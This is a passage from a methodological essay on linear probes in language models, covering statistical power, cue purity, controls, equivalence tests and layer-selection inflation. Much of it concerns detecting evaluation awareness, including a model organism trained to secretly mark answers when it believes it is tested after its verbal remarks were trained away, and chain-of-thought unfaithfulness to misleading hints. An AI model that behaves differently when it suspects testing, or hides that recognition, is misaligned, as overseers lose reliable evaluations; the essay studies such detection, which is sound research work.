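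When the classes are unequal, the size of the smaller one limits how weak a signal the probe can detect. σ₀ cannot fall below 1/√(12n₋), however many positives there are. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), on what language models know but fail to produce, includes a probe question with only 18 to 41 English items in one class. The detectable AUROC is then at least 0.67 for 18 items and 0.61 for 41, even with unlimited items in the other class. Of eight confidence intervals for this kind of probe, one excluded 0.5, which is about as many as chance would produce. The paper correctly describes the question as underpowered rather than as a settled negative.

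All these figures concern the AUROC of the probe that the experimenter actually trained, which may be far below what the feature allows. Take activations with 4,096 entries, independent noise of standard deviation 1, and class means 2 apart. The best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.92. A difference-of-means probe estimated from m prompts per class has about

d′ = s² / √(s² + 2 · 4,096/m)

with s = 2, which gives:

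| Training prompts per class | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on new prompts | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

A probe trained on 16 prompts per class would miss this feature about half the time, even with a test set of 400. The miss rate may be lower in practice, because matched pairs cancel some of the noise and real activations vary mostly along fewer directions. Still, a power calculation based only on test set size can make a null result look much more informative than it is.

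Adding more flexible probes may not strengthen a null result either. Hai and Li compared three kinds of probe in 72 settings with 300 sentences each. The linear probe detected a signal in 69, a small neural network in 53, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary in 46. The flexible probes lost more to noise than they gained, so their failures add less evidence of absence than the number of failed probes suggests. The signals were words such as "man" and "woman", which a linear probe detects easily, and the ranking would be different for an XOR feature.

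### When only some prompts carry the cue

Every prompt in Heidari and colleagues' training pairs states who is typing, but most prompts in a realistic collection give no sign of this. Hai and Li model this with a purity α, the share of inputs that contain the cue. The inputs with the cue form two clusters, one for each class, whose centres are s standard deviations apart, so s is the d′ of the best linear probe. The remaining inputs lie halfway between the clusters, whatever their label.

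To find the AUROC, draw one random positive input and one random negative one. With probability α² both carry the cue and their average scores differ by s. With probability 2α(1 − α) only one does, and the difference is s/2. Otherwise the comparison is a coin toss. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

α² · Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) · Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

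| Share of inputs with the cue | s = 1 | s = 2 | Very large s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

If a tenth of the prompts reveal a feature, a probe can score at most 0.60, even when the model encodes that feature perfectly. The maximum falls to 0.55 if the cue occurs in test prompts but never in user prompts. Under Hai and Li's assumptions, the formula limits every classifier, linear or not, because the other inputs contain nothing to detect.

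They tested the formula on four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When every sentence contained a marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When 30% of sentences did, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, a little below the predicted ceiling of about 0.755. Across nine purities, predictions based on a value of s measured at full purity had a median error of 0.015.

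That is a less demanding test of the theory than it seems. The measured separations (s) were between 8 and 40, and the predicted curve is practically the same for any s above about 6.6, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic of dilution but hardly tests whether the measured s matters. Hai and Li also assigned random labels to the unmarked sentences, which guarantees that those sentences carry no signal about the label. In natural text, unmarked sentences might carry one. Their gender probes, trained only on marked sentences, ranked unmarked sentences about occupations by gender stereotype with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87. Similarly, a prompt with no explicit sign of a test may still resemble one.

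Setting the ceiling equal to the detectable AUROC gives the smallest share of cue-bearing inputs that a test can detect. Hai and Li offer a short formula for it,

α* ≈ 2.05 · (1.645 + 0.842) / (s√n)

for 80% power and n test items. It holds only when s is small, because it treats the AUROC as rising in proportion to s, and the AUROC stops rising once the clusters are well apart. With 400 test items:

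| Separation s | Short formula | Full condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 26% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 7.5% |

For s = 10, the short formula gives a minimum of 10 cue-bearing prompts in 400, but the real minimum is 30. For large s, one has to solve the full condition, and the answer barely depends on s. Both columns assume the best possible probe. In Hai and Li's simulations, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the calculated share.

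The calculation also needs a value for s, and templated prompts inflate it. When the researchers replaced their template sentences with paraphrases, the measured separation fell by about half, and for gender in Qwen it fell from 8.3 to 2.8.

They recommend choosing the smallest effect of interest before probing and working out how many test items are needed to detect it. If the collection has fewer items than that, the experimenter should report that it is underpowered for that effect. A null result counts as "powered" only if the collection is large enough, and even then the claim is limited to linear signals of at least that size at that purity.

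### Planting a signal of known strength

A positive control measures the miss rate directly. The experimenter takes prompts unrelated to testing, randomly assigns them to two classes, and adds a small vector to the activations of one class. The experimenter then runs the entire procedure, including the choice of layer and penalty, on these altered activations. Repeating this with many random directions and several vector lengths shows how strong a signal must be for the procedure to detect it 80% of the time. This estimate accounts for the sensitivity lost to a small training set, which the formula for σ₀ leaves out.

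*SeqMaestro* (2026), a method for interpreting models of nucleotide sequences, plants a signal by generating artificial labels from five real features, then checks whether the analysis recovers those five. The paper points out that an empty result is informative only if the analysis recovers a planted effect of comparable size.

The requirement of comparable size is hard to meet. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports a negative result about 148 training checkpoints. To check what the test could have detected, the researchers injected a known signal at increasing strengths. The test detected it reliably only at about 7.7 times the level observed in the real data, so it could have missed a real effect several times larger than the observed one. This calibration covers only signals of the kind they injected.

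A test that is sensitive in one model may not be sensitive in another, and the control used to check its sensitivity can also fail. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers removed directions that ought to matter for predicting a concept and counted how often their test detected the effect. The test detected it for 79% and 100% of features at two layers of the small model Pythia-160m, but for only 55% and 7% at two layers of Pythia-410m. At the layer with the 7% rate, removing the direction usually harmed the prediction of other words more than that of the concept. The researchers had therefore not produced the effect they intended, so the low rate might not mean that the test was insensitive.

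Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gives an example of a null result that came partly from the instrument. Gemma-4-31B had to choose between two routes through a small network of states described in the prompt. A probe used the activation just before the answer to pick, from six candidates, a state on the route the model did not choose. Sion preregistered the analysis and ran it once on a sealed test set. In 293 pairs of related networks, the probe was right about both members of a pair 2.0% of the time. Guessing would give 2.8%, and a simple classifier that used some features of the text and the model's choice got 19.5%.

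The comparison with the text classifier had already given reason to doubt the probe, since the activations come from that text. Sion later found that the probe could not reliably identify even some labels printed in the prompt. The probe represented each candidate by its input embedding, without any context, which evidently gave it too little information to match against the activation. Because the probe had failed this positive control, its null result provided little evidence about the model.

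In a follow-up, Sion used candidate representations taken from the context and built pairs in which these stayed identical while the correct answer changed. A decoder given only those representations and the model's choice could not exceed 50% accuracy. The new probe passed its positive controls and was right 52.1% of the time (p = 0.18, 141 groups of related networks). Sion still declines to infer absence, reasoning that a failed detection supports conclusions only about the instrument and the population tested. But Sion also insists that a null result from a sensitive, well-powered test must be able to count against a specific hypothesis, since otherwise no result could.

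The follow-up supports a somewhat stronger conclusion than Sion draws. If the test was one-sided, a p-value of 0.18 implies a standard error of about 0.023, so the data exclude an accuracy above roughly 56% for this probe in this condition. This is evidence against the other route being easy to read at that position, though it does not show that the model ignores that route.

Planting a signal in the activations does not test whether the prompts elicit the feature. Testing that requires a control in the text, such as a similarly subtle contrast that the model has been shown to use. For the evaluator prompts, the contrast between a lawyer and a neighbour could also serve as this control, if the model's answers differ between the two.

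### Models that never learned the concept

A negative control shows what score to expect when the feature is absent, and that score is often above chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests linear probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. After the embeddings passed through randomized layers of Pythia-160m, the probes still reached an R² of about 0.38 at the last layer. An R² of 0.38 in a trained model would therefore be no evidence that its layers had learned any geography.

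False alarms weaken null results as well as detections. If the procedure reports a feature in 60% of models that lack it, then a is 0.4 instead of 0.95. With a miss rate of 20%, a null result then lowers the probability that the feature is present from 50% to 33%, rather than to 17%.

A random network lacks every learned feature, not just the concept being probed. A closer control is a model trained on the same data with the concept removed. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) does something similar with bird photographs. The researchers chose 24 combinations of a species and a visual attribute, reduced the training examples of each, retrained the network, and ran a linear probe on unchanged test images. The attribute still occurred in other species, so this tests for a missing combination rather than a missing concept.

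Removing a concept entirely from a model's training is difficult. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) filtered objects out of the fine-tuning data by deleting every image–text pair that named or probably showed them. The language model inside the system still recognized the objects, presumably from its earlier training, and the paper warns of indirect leaks that the researchers may not know about. The concept of being tested would be harder to remove. A developer could delete every document that mentions AI evaluation, but the remaining text would still describe school exams, job interviews and undercover inspectors. If a probe found the feature in such a model, the experimenter could not tell whether the probe was unreliable or the model had learned about tests from text about exams.

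### Showing that an effect is small

A standard significance test can fail to reject "no effect" simply because there are too few data. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter picks a margin δ and tests two hypotheses, that the AUROC is at least 0.5 + δ and that it is at most 0.5 − δ. Rejecting both places the AUROC inside the margin. It is also possible to leave δ open and report the smallest margin that the data support,

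δ = |AUROC − 0.5| + 1.645 · SE

where SE is the standard error of the AUROC. For a probe that scores 0.52 on a separate test set:

| Test items, half in each class | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AUROC is below | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

A confidence interval, unlike a power calculation, uses the observed score. In a test with 400 items and 80% power to detect an AUROC of 0.57, probes that score 0.49 and 0.54 both give null results. The interval around 0.49 excludes 0.57, but the interval around 0.54 extends to 0.59, so an AUROC of 0.57 is still plausible for that probe.

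*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) applied this method to models' reports about themselves. The experiment altered the activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 paired trials, the answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, and the equivalence test put the advantage over chance below 0.0015. As a positive control, Ferrara trained one model to report such changes, and it detected all 100 alterations in a held-out test without a false alarm. Because that model was almost perfect, the control shows that the procedure can register a strong signal but not that it would register a faint one. The evidence against a faint signal has to come from the equivalence test.

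The margin of 0.0015 is surprisingly narrow, because scores that varied freely would have a standard error of about 0.004 with this many trials. It is probably this narrow because many answers never varied. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer in every usable trial, which fixes its AUROC at 0.5. Its stated confidence did vary and separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. Linear probes on the activations identified alterations with 75% and 96% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara tried them. The bound is therefore sound for yes-or-no answers, but it is not evidence about what the activations contain.

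For a probe, "smaller than X" likewise applies to the probe's score, and what it implies about the feature depends on how many prompts carry the cue. Suppose an experiment shows that the AUROC is below 0.57. If every prompt carries the cue and the probe is close to the best possible one, the class means are less than about 0.25 standard deviations apart, so the feature is very weak. If only a tenth of the prompts carry it, the purity formula gives 0.55 for s = 2 and 0.60 for a very large s. The result then rules out a near-perfect feature but not one with s = 2, which would score 0.92 if every prompt carried the cue.

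## What a faint signal shows

Suppose a probe trained to separate prompts labeled "test" from those labeled "ordinary use" reaches an AUROC of 0.60 on new prompts, and the test set is large enough to rule out chance. Something in the activations correlates with the label, but the score alone doesn't show whether the probe picked up a little evidence in every prompt or a lot in a few, or what that evidence is about.

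### Two sources of the same score

Both cases follow from Hai and Li's purity law. If every prompt carries the cue, the best possible AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where s is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.60 then requires

s = √2 · z(0.60) = 1.414 × 0.253 ≈ 0.36

If only a share α of the prompts carries the cue, but the cue separates those prompts completely, the law becomes

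AUROC = ½ + α(2 − α)/2

and an AUROC of 0.60 requires α = 1 − √0.8, or about 10.6%. Many combinations in between give the same score:

| Separation s where the cue is present | 0.36 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts with the cue | 100% | 37% | 20% | 13% | 11% |

(The law assumes that cues are equally common in both classes. If only test prompts carry one, a complete separation has to occur in 20% of them.)

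A histogram of the scores can distinguish the two extremes. With a slight separation everywhere, the histogram shows two bell curves that almost coincide. With a complete separation in a few prompts, most scores form one shared bell curve, and there is a small group of test prompts far to the right and a small group of user prompts far to the left. For 1,000 prompts of each kind, the calculated differences are large:

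| | Slight separation everywhere | Complete separation in 10.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts among the top 5% of scores | 68% | 100% |
| AUROC after removing the top and bottom 5% | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Even 200 prompts provide some evidence. Complete separation would give test prompts all ten of the highest scores, while slight separation would do so only about 2% of the time. The histogram is less useful if the probe's direction is noisy, because unrelated variation makes the small groups hard to distinguish from the rest. Training the probe on prompts that all state the cue and applying it to the mixed collection reduces this problem.

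Scoring each cue separately is a more direct check. The experimenter sorts the prompts by cue before looking at any scores, then compares each group of test prompts with matching user prompts. If the probe separates the prompts slightly in every group, each group scores about 0.60, but if it completely separates only a few prompts that share a cue, that cue's group scores nearly 1 and the others score 0.50.

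### Correlated cues, positions and text

A probe can also reach an AUROC of 0.60 by perfectly detecting a different property. Suppose that 60% of test prompts and 40% of user prompts are formal, and that the probe detects only formality. A random test prompt scores higher than a random user prompt in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs, and 48% of pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. Within formal prompts alone, or informal prompts alone, the AUROC is 0.50. Balancing the suspected cue, here formality, across the two classes therefore removes the signal.

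Small flaws in the test data can make a probe's response to such a cue look weaker than it is. Devbunova's standard probe classified nearly all user messages as tests after they were rewritten in benchmark format. With an earlier version of the multiple-choice rewrites, some of which accidentally contained answers, it classified only 55–70% as tests. Someone who saw just the earlier result might have concluded that format explained only part of the probe's behaviour.

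An abstract feature can look faint because the experimenter reads it at the wrong token. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, one probe predicted whether a specially trained model would signal that it had recognized a test. On WildChat prompts, its AUROC was 0.50 at the last token of the user's message and 0.79 at the end of the template markers that open the answer, with the layer chosen separately for each position. If this is why a signal is faint, reading at a better token should raise the scores for all cues together.

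The activations may also only pass on information from the text. If a word-frequency classifier also reaches 0.60, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has added anything. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) applies probes that detect test prompts to 35 open models. The highest AUROC, 0.86, came from a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and the probes separated the prompts well even where the models' own answers were near chance. Both results are consistent with the probes mostly reading properties of the text that even a small model carries forward.

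### The best of many layers

With 100 test prompts and 100 user prompts, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.041. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If 32 layers contained no signal and gave independent scores, the best one would therefore average

0.5 + 2.07 × 0.041 ≈ 0.58

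| Independent layers without any signal | 1 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC of the best layer | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Value that the best layer exceeds 5% of the time | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Chance that the best layer reaches 0.60 | 0.7% | 6% | 21% |

An AUROC of 0.60 is strong evidence of a signal at a layer chosen in advance, but weak evidence at the best of 32.

In a real model, layers are correlated because each one adds to the same residual stream. Neighbouring activations are similar, so a prompt that happens to score high at one layer tends to score high at the next. The 32 scores therefore give fewer separate chances of a lucky result. If every pair of layers had a correlation of ρ, the average best score would be 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.041 × √(1 − ρ), which is 0.56 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.54 for ρ = 0.8. If all layers gave identical scores, choosing the best one would not inflate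 the result.

Since nobody knows the correlations in advance, the experimenter has to measure the inflation with the shuffled-label test. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), each repetition swaps the labels at random within pairs of true and false statements and records the best AUROC over 29 layers. After B repetitions, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

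With 200 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which probes for binding pockets in proteins, uses the same shuffled labels at every layer within each repetition. This preserves the correlation between layers and shows how often several adjacent layers exceed the threshold together by chance, so an experimenter does not mistake one lucky result for several confirmations.

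Choosing the best layer can inflate a probe's score considerably. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.49 over all layers, but the best layer reached between 0.50 and 0.62, depending on the model and writing style. With real labels, the scores were 0.71 to 0.77. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), which studies a family of Polish models, the best layer averaged around 0.65 with shuffled labels, and probes trained on real labels had to exceed 0.72–0.74 to count as detections. The paper treats an AUROC of 0.4 as equivalent to 0.6, so a layer can score well by deviating from 0.5 in either direction.

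Shuffling labels is not a sufficient check on a probe trained on another dataset, because if two groups of prompts differ in many ways, many unrelated directions will separate them. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) therefore also compares its probes with 2,000 random directions. One probe, trained on the dataset NQ-Swap, scored at most 0.70 on new material, and the researchers could not distinguish it from a random direction after correcting for the 21 layers tested. A probe trained on the new material scored 0.93–0.96, so the distinction was easy to decode, but the NQ-Swap probe did not clearly detect it.

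### When a model mentions a hint

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, obtained both strong and faint signals with the same procedure. They gave three instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. They used a linear probe to predict whether the model's written reasoning would acknowledge the cue.

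| Questions | AUROC across models and cues |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.71–0.98 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.62–0.94 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.61–0.70 |
| Pooled cues or pooled question sets | about 0.57–0.60 |

The training AUROC was 1.00 in every case, as expected when each activation vector has more entries than there are training examples, so it did not help distinguish a probe that scored 0.98 on new questions from one that scored 0.61.

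The researchers chose each layer by its score on the test questions, which they acknowledge makes the results optimistic. A typical GPQA test set had about 137 questions. With equal classes and 32 independent layers, the best layer's score would average 0.60 even if no probe detected a signal, and would exceed 0.65 only 5% of the time. Half of the twelve GPQA scores are 0.64 or lower. Even the highest, 0.70, is doubtful, because it comes from Qwen-3.5 9B with a cue that the model acknowledged in only 41 of 283 training examples. If the test set had the same proportions, about 20 of its 139 answers were positive, and the best layer's score would exceed 0.71 by chance in 5% of cases.

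However, the twelve scores average 0.655, which is probably higher than selection alone would produce. GPQA therefore likely contains a real but faint signal, although most of the individual scores do not establish one. Some of the lower pooled scores are better evidence because their test sets were about four times as large. But a pooled probe can also beat chance by detecting which cue a prompt contains, since models acknowledge some cues more often than others.

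The GPQA signal may also be much stronger than the probes suggest. Take a difference-of-means probe on activations with 4,096 entries and independent noise. If it scores 0.60, the best possible probe would do better:

| Training prompts per class | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the best possible linear probe | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The gap is probably smaller for real activations. An experimenter can check by adding training examples and observing whether the score rises.

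The cues ranked differently by steering effect than by probe score. In Gemma-3 12B, the GPQA cue with the highest probe score (0.66) had the smallest steering effect, increasing acknowledgment by one percentage point. For a cue with a probe score of 0.64, steering increased it by 18 points. The comparison is imperfect because the steering vectors were not the probes' directions and each acted at a different layer. Still, a faint probe score did not indicate how much steering could increase acknowledgment.

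### A model that marks the tests it recognizes

Studies of whether models recognize tests usually lack a label for what the model recognized on each prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an attempt to create one. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most remarks about tests from the model's reasoning, but the model still added the sign.

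The model marked 99.7% of its answers to MMLU questions and 14.8% of its answers to WildChat messages when a system prompt identified it as one of these models. When the prompt added that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset where the researchers tried this, so the sign depends on more than the question's format.

They then used ten probes built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. Within each of four datasets, the probes predicted which answers would contain the sign. The table gives the AUROC just before the model starts to reason.

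| Dataset | Best probe | Direction from 16 evaluator–user pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| BBH | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The best probe was trained on sentences in which the original model remarked on a test. The borrowed directions, computed from contrasting prompts, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of them, which uses the same 16 pairs as Heidari and colleagues, scored 0.93 on BBH, probably because of a correlated cue. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97.

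The median of 0.66 combines two fairly strong results with two near chance, so it does not describe any of the four datasets. A mixture of recognized and unrecognized cues would produce this pattern. The median may also be no higher than unrelated directions would achieve. When the researchers chose the layer in the same way for 12 neutral directions, the 95th percentile of those directions' scores, again as a median over the datasets, was 0.69. This comparison is rough because 12 directions are too few to estimate a 95th percentile precisely.

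The labels are also noisier than the stable marking rates suggest. Each prompt's label comes from a single answer, which the researchers justify by showing that the marking rates stayed stable when they sampled new answers. But the overall rate can be stable even if different prompts get the sign each time. On 200 EvalAwareBench prompts, the rate averaged 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between samples. If every prompt had the same 11.9% chance of a sign, the standard deviation would be 2.3 points, which is not much larger. (On BBH the corresponding figures are 1.1 and 3.4 points.) Which EvalAwareBench answers contain the sign may therefore be largely random, and no probe can predict the random part. The labels there are probably not entirely random, because another method, which asks a copy of the model about the activation, reached 0.70.

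The sign also doesn't accompany every kind of recognition. It tends to appear on prompts where the original model's output described the question as exam-like (rank correlation 0.42), but not on prompts where the output expressed suspicion that the user was testing the model (−0.09).

Steering along the 16-pair direction raised the marking rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.9%. The same direction had been useless for predicting the sign there. It may affect whether the model marks an answer even though the differences between WildChat prompts do not appear along it, or steering may act through a route that the model does not normally use.

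Without such a label, an experimenter can usually only compare datasets. Heidari and colleagues' direction separated MASK from WildChat with an AUROC above 0.7 in six models, but in this seventh model it could not rank WildChat prompts by whether the model would mark them as tests. A faint signal between datasets is therefore weak evidence about what a model recognizes on a single prompt. Near-chance scores are also weak evidence that a model does not recognize tests, because this model marked some EvalAwareBench and Triggers prompts as tests and the probes did not identify which.

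### A faint signal that grows after instruction tuning

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.60 in a base model and a refit probe has an AUROC of 0.80 in the instruction-tuned version, on the same plain prompts. These values are invented, but the evaluator direction's AUROC also rose after SFT in Olmo 3. The feature could have become stronger. If every prompt carries the cue, the separation has grown from 0.36 to 1.19 standard deviations. The feature could instead respond to more cues. If separation is complete whenever the feature responds, the share of prompts where it responds has grown from 11% to 37%.

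The table adds the other explanations and lists what each one predicts. "Base probe" means the probe trained on the base model and applied unchanged to the tuned model.

| Explanation of the base score | Scores for each cue in the base model | Base probe in the tuned model | Cosine between the two directions | Steering the tuned model with the base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak shared feature, later amplified | Slightly above chance for every cue, including cues left out of training | Nearly as good as the tuned model's own probe | High after allowing for noise | More remarks about tests |
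| One cue registered fully, others added later | Near 1 for one cue, 0.50 for the rest | Good on the old cue; good on new ones only if they share its direction | High only if the cues share a direction | Works if the cues share a direction |
| Correlated cue, such as format | Chance once format is balanced | Chance once format is balanced | Could be anything | May change style, with no specific effect on remarks about tests |
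| Shared feature read at a poor position | Higher for all cues at another token | Better when trained and tested at better positions | Higher between better positions | Stronger with the direction from a better position |
| Text passed on | No better than a text classifier | No better than a text classifier | Could be anything | No more effect than an unrelated direction |
| Chance at the best layer | Around 0.50 on new prompts | Around 0.50 | Near 0 with separate training prompts | No more effect than a random direction |

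Post-training may also add a new feature alongside any of these. The base probe would then stay near 0.60 in the tuned model, and the tuned model's direction would steer that model much better than the base direction would.

Cosines are the least useful of these predictions when the signal is faint, because noise lowers them. If a probe in the example with 4,096 entries scores 0.60 after training on 1,000 prompts per class, two independent estimates of its direction would have a cosine of only about 0.12. Transfer and per-cue scores on new prompts avoid this problem.

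Steering results depend on how the experimenter counts remarks about tests. Heidari and colleagues scored the same unsteered answers with a second, looser judge, which rated awareness from 0 to 100 without detailed definitions. For Olmo 3 7B, the share of answers scoring above zero rose from 9% in the base model to 67% after SFT, compared with a rise from 0.5% to 3.7% under the strict judge. The looser judge often gave high scores for reasoning about an assigned role or the instructions. Of 80 answers from four reasoning models that the looser judge rated at least 75 and the strict judge rated 0, only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation. An experimenter who used only the looser judge could have mistaken more frequent discussion of instructions for a large increase in awareness of tests.

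The wording of a claim should reflect which of these checks the experimenter has made. With invented results, it might read as follows:

| What the experimenter has found | Wording that fits |
|---|---|
| 0.60 at the best of 32 layers, no correction | "The best layer reached 0.60, which may be due to the choice of layer." |
| 0.60 at a layer fixed in advance, clearly above chance | "At this token and layer, a linear probe weakly separates our test prompts from our user prompts." |
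| The whole signal comes from one cue | "The probe separates prompts that mention an evaluator. We detected no signal for the other cues." |
| Transfer to left-out cues, above text baselines and with format balanced | "The base model's activations contain a weak linear signal that several cues of testing share." |
| A higher score after tuning, same prompts and procedure | "The label is easier to decode after instruction tuning." |
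| The base probe also transfers, and its direction steers the tuned model more than unrelated directions do | "The tuned model retains a direction from the base model that can influence its remarks about tests." |

To claim that instruction tuning amplified the model's awareness of being tested, an experimenter would need more than the last row. They would also have to show that the separation along the base direction grew relative to the noise, that it grew for several cues, and that the two models still differ when the probe is applied at a better position.
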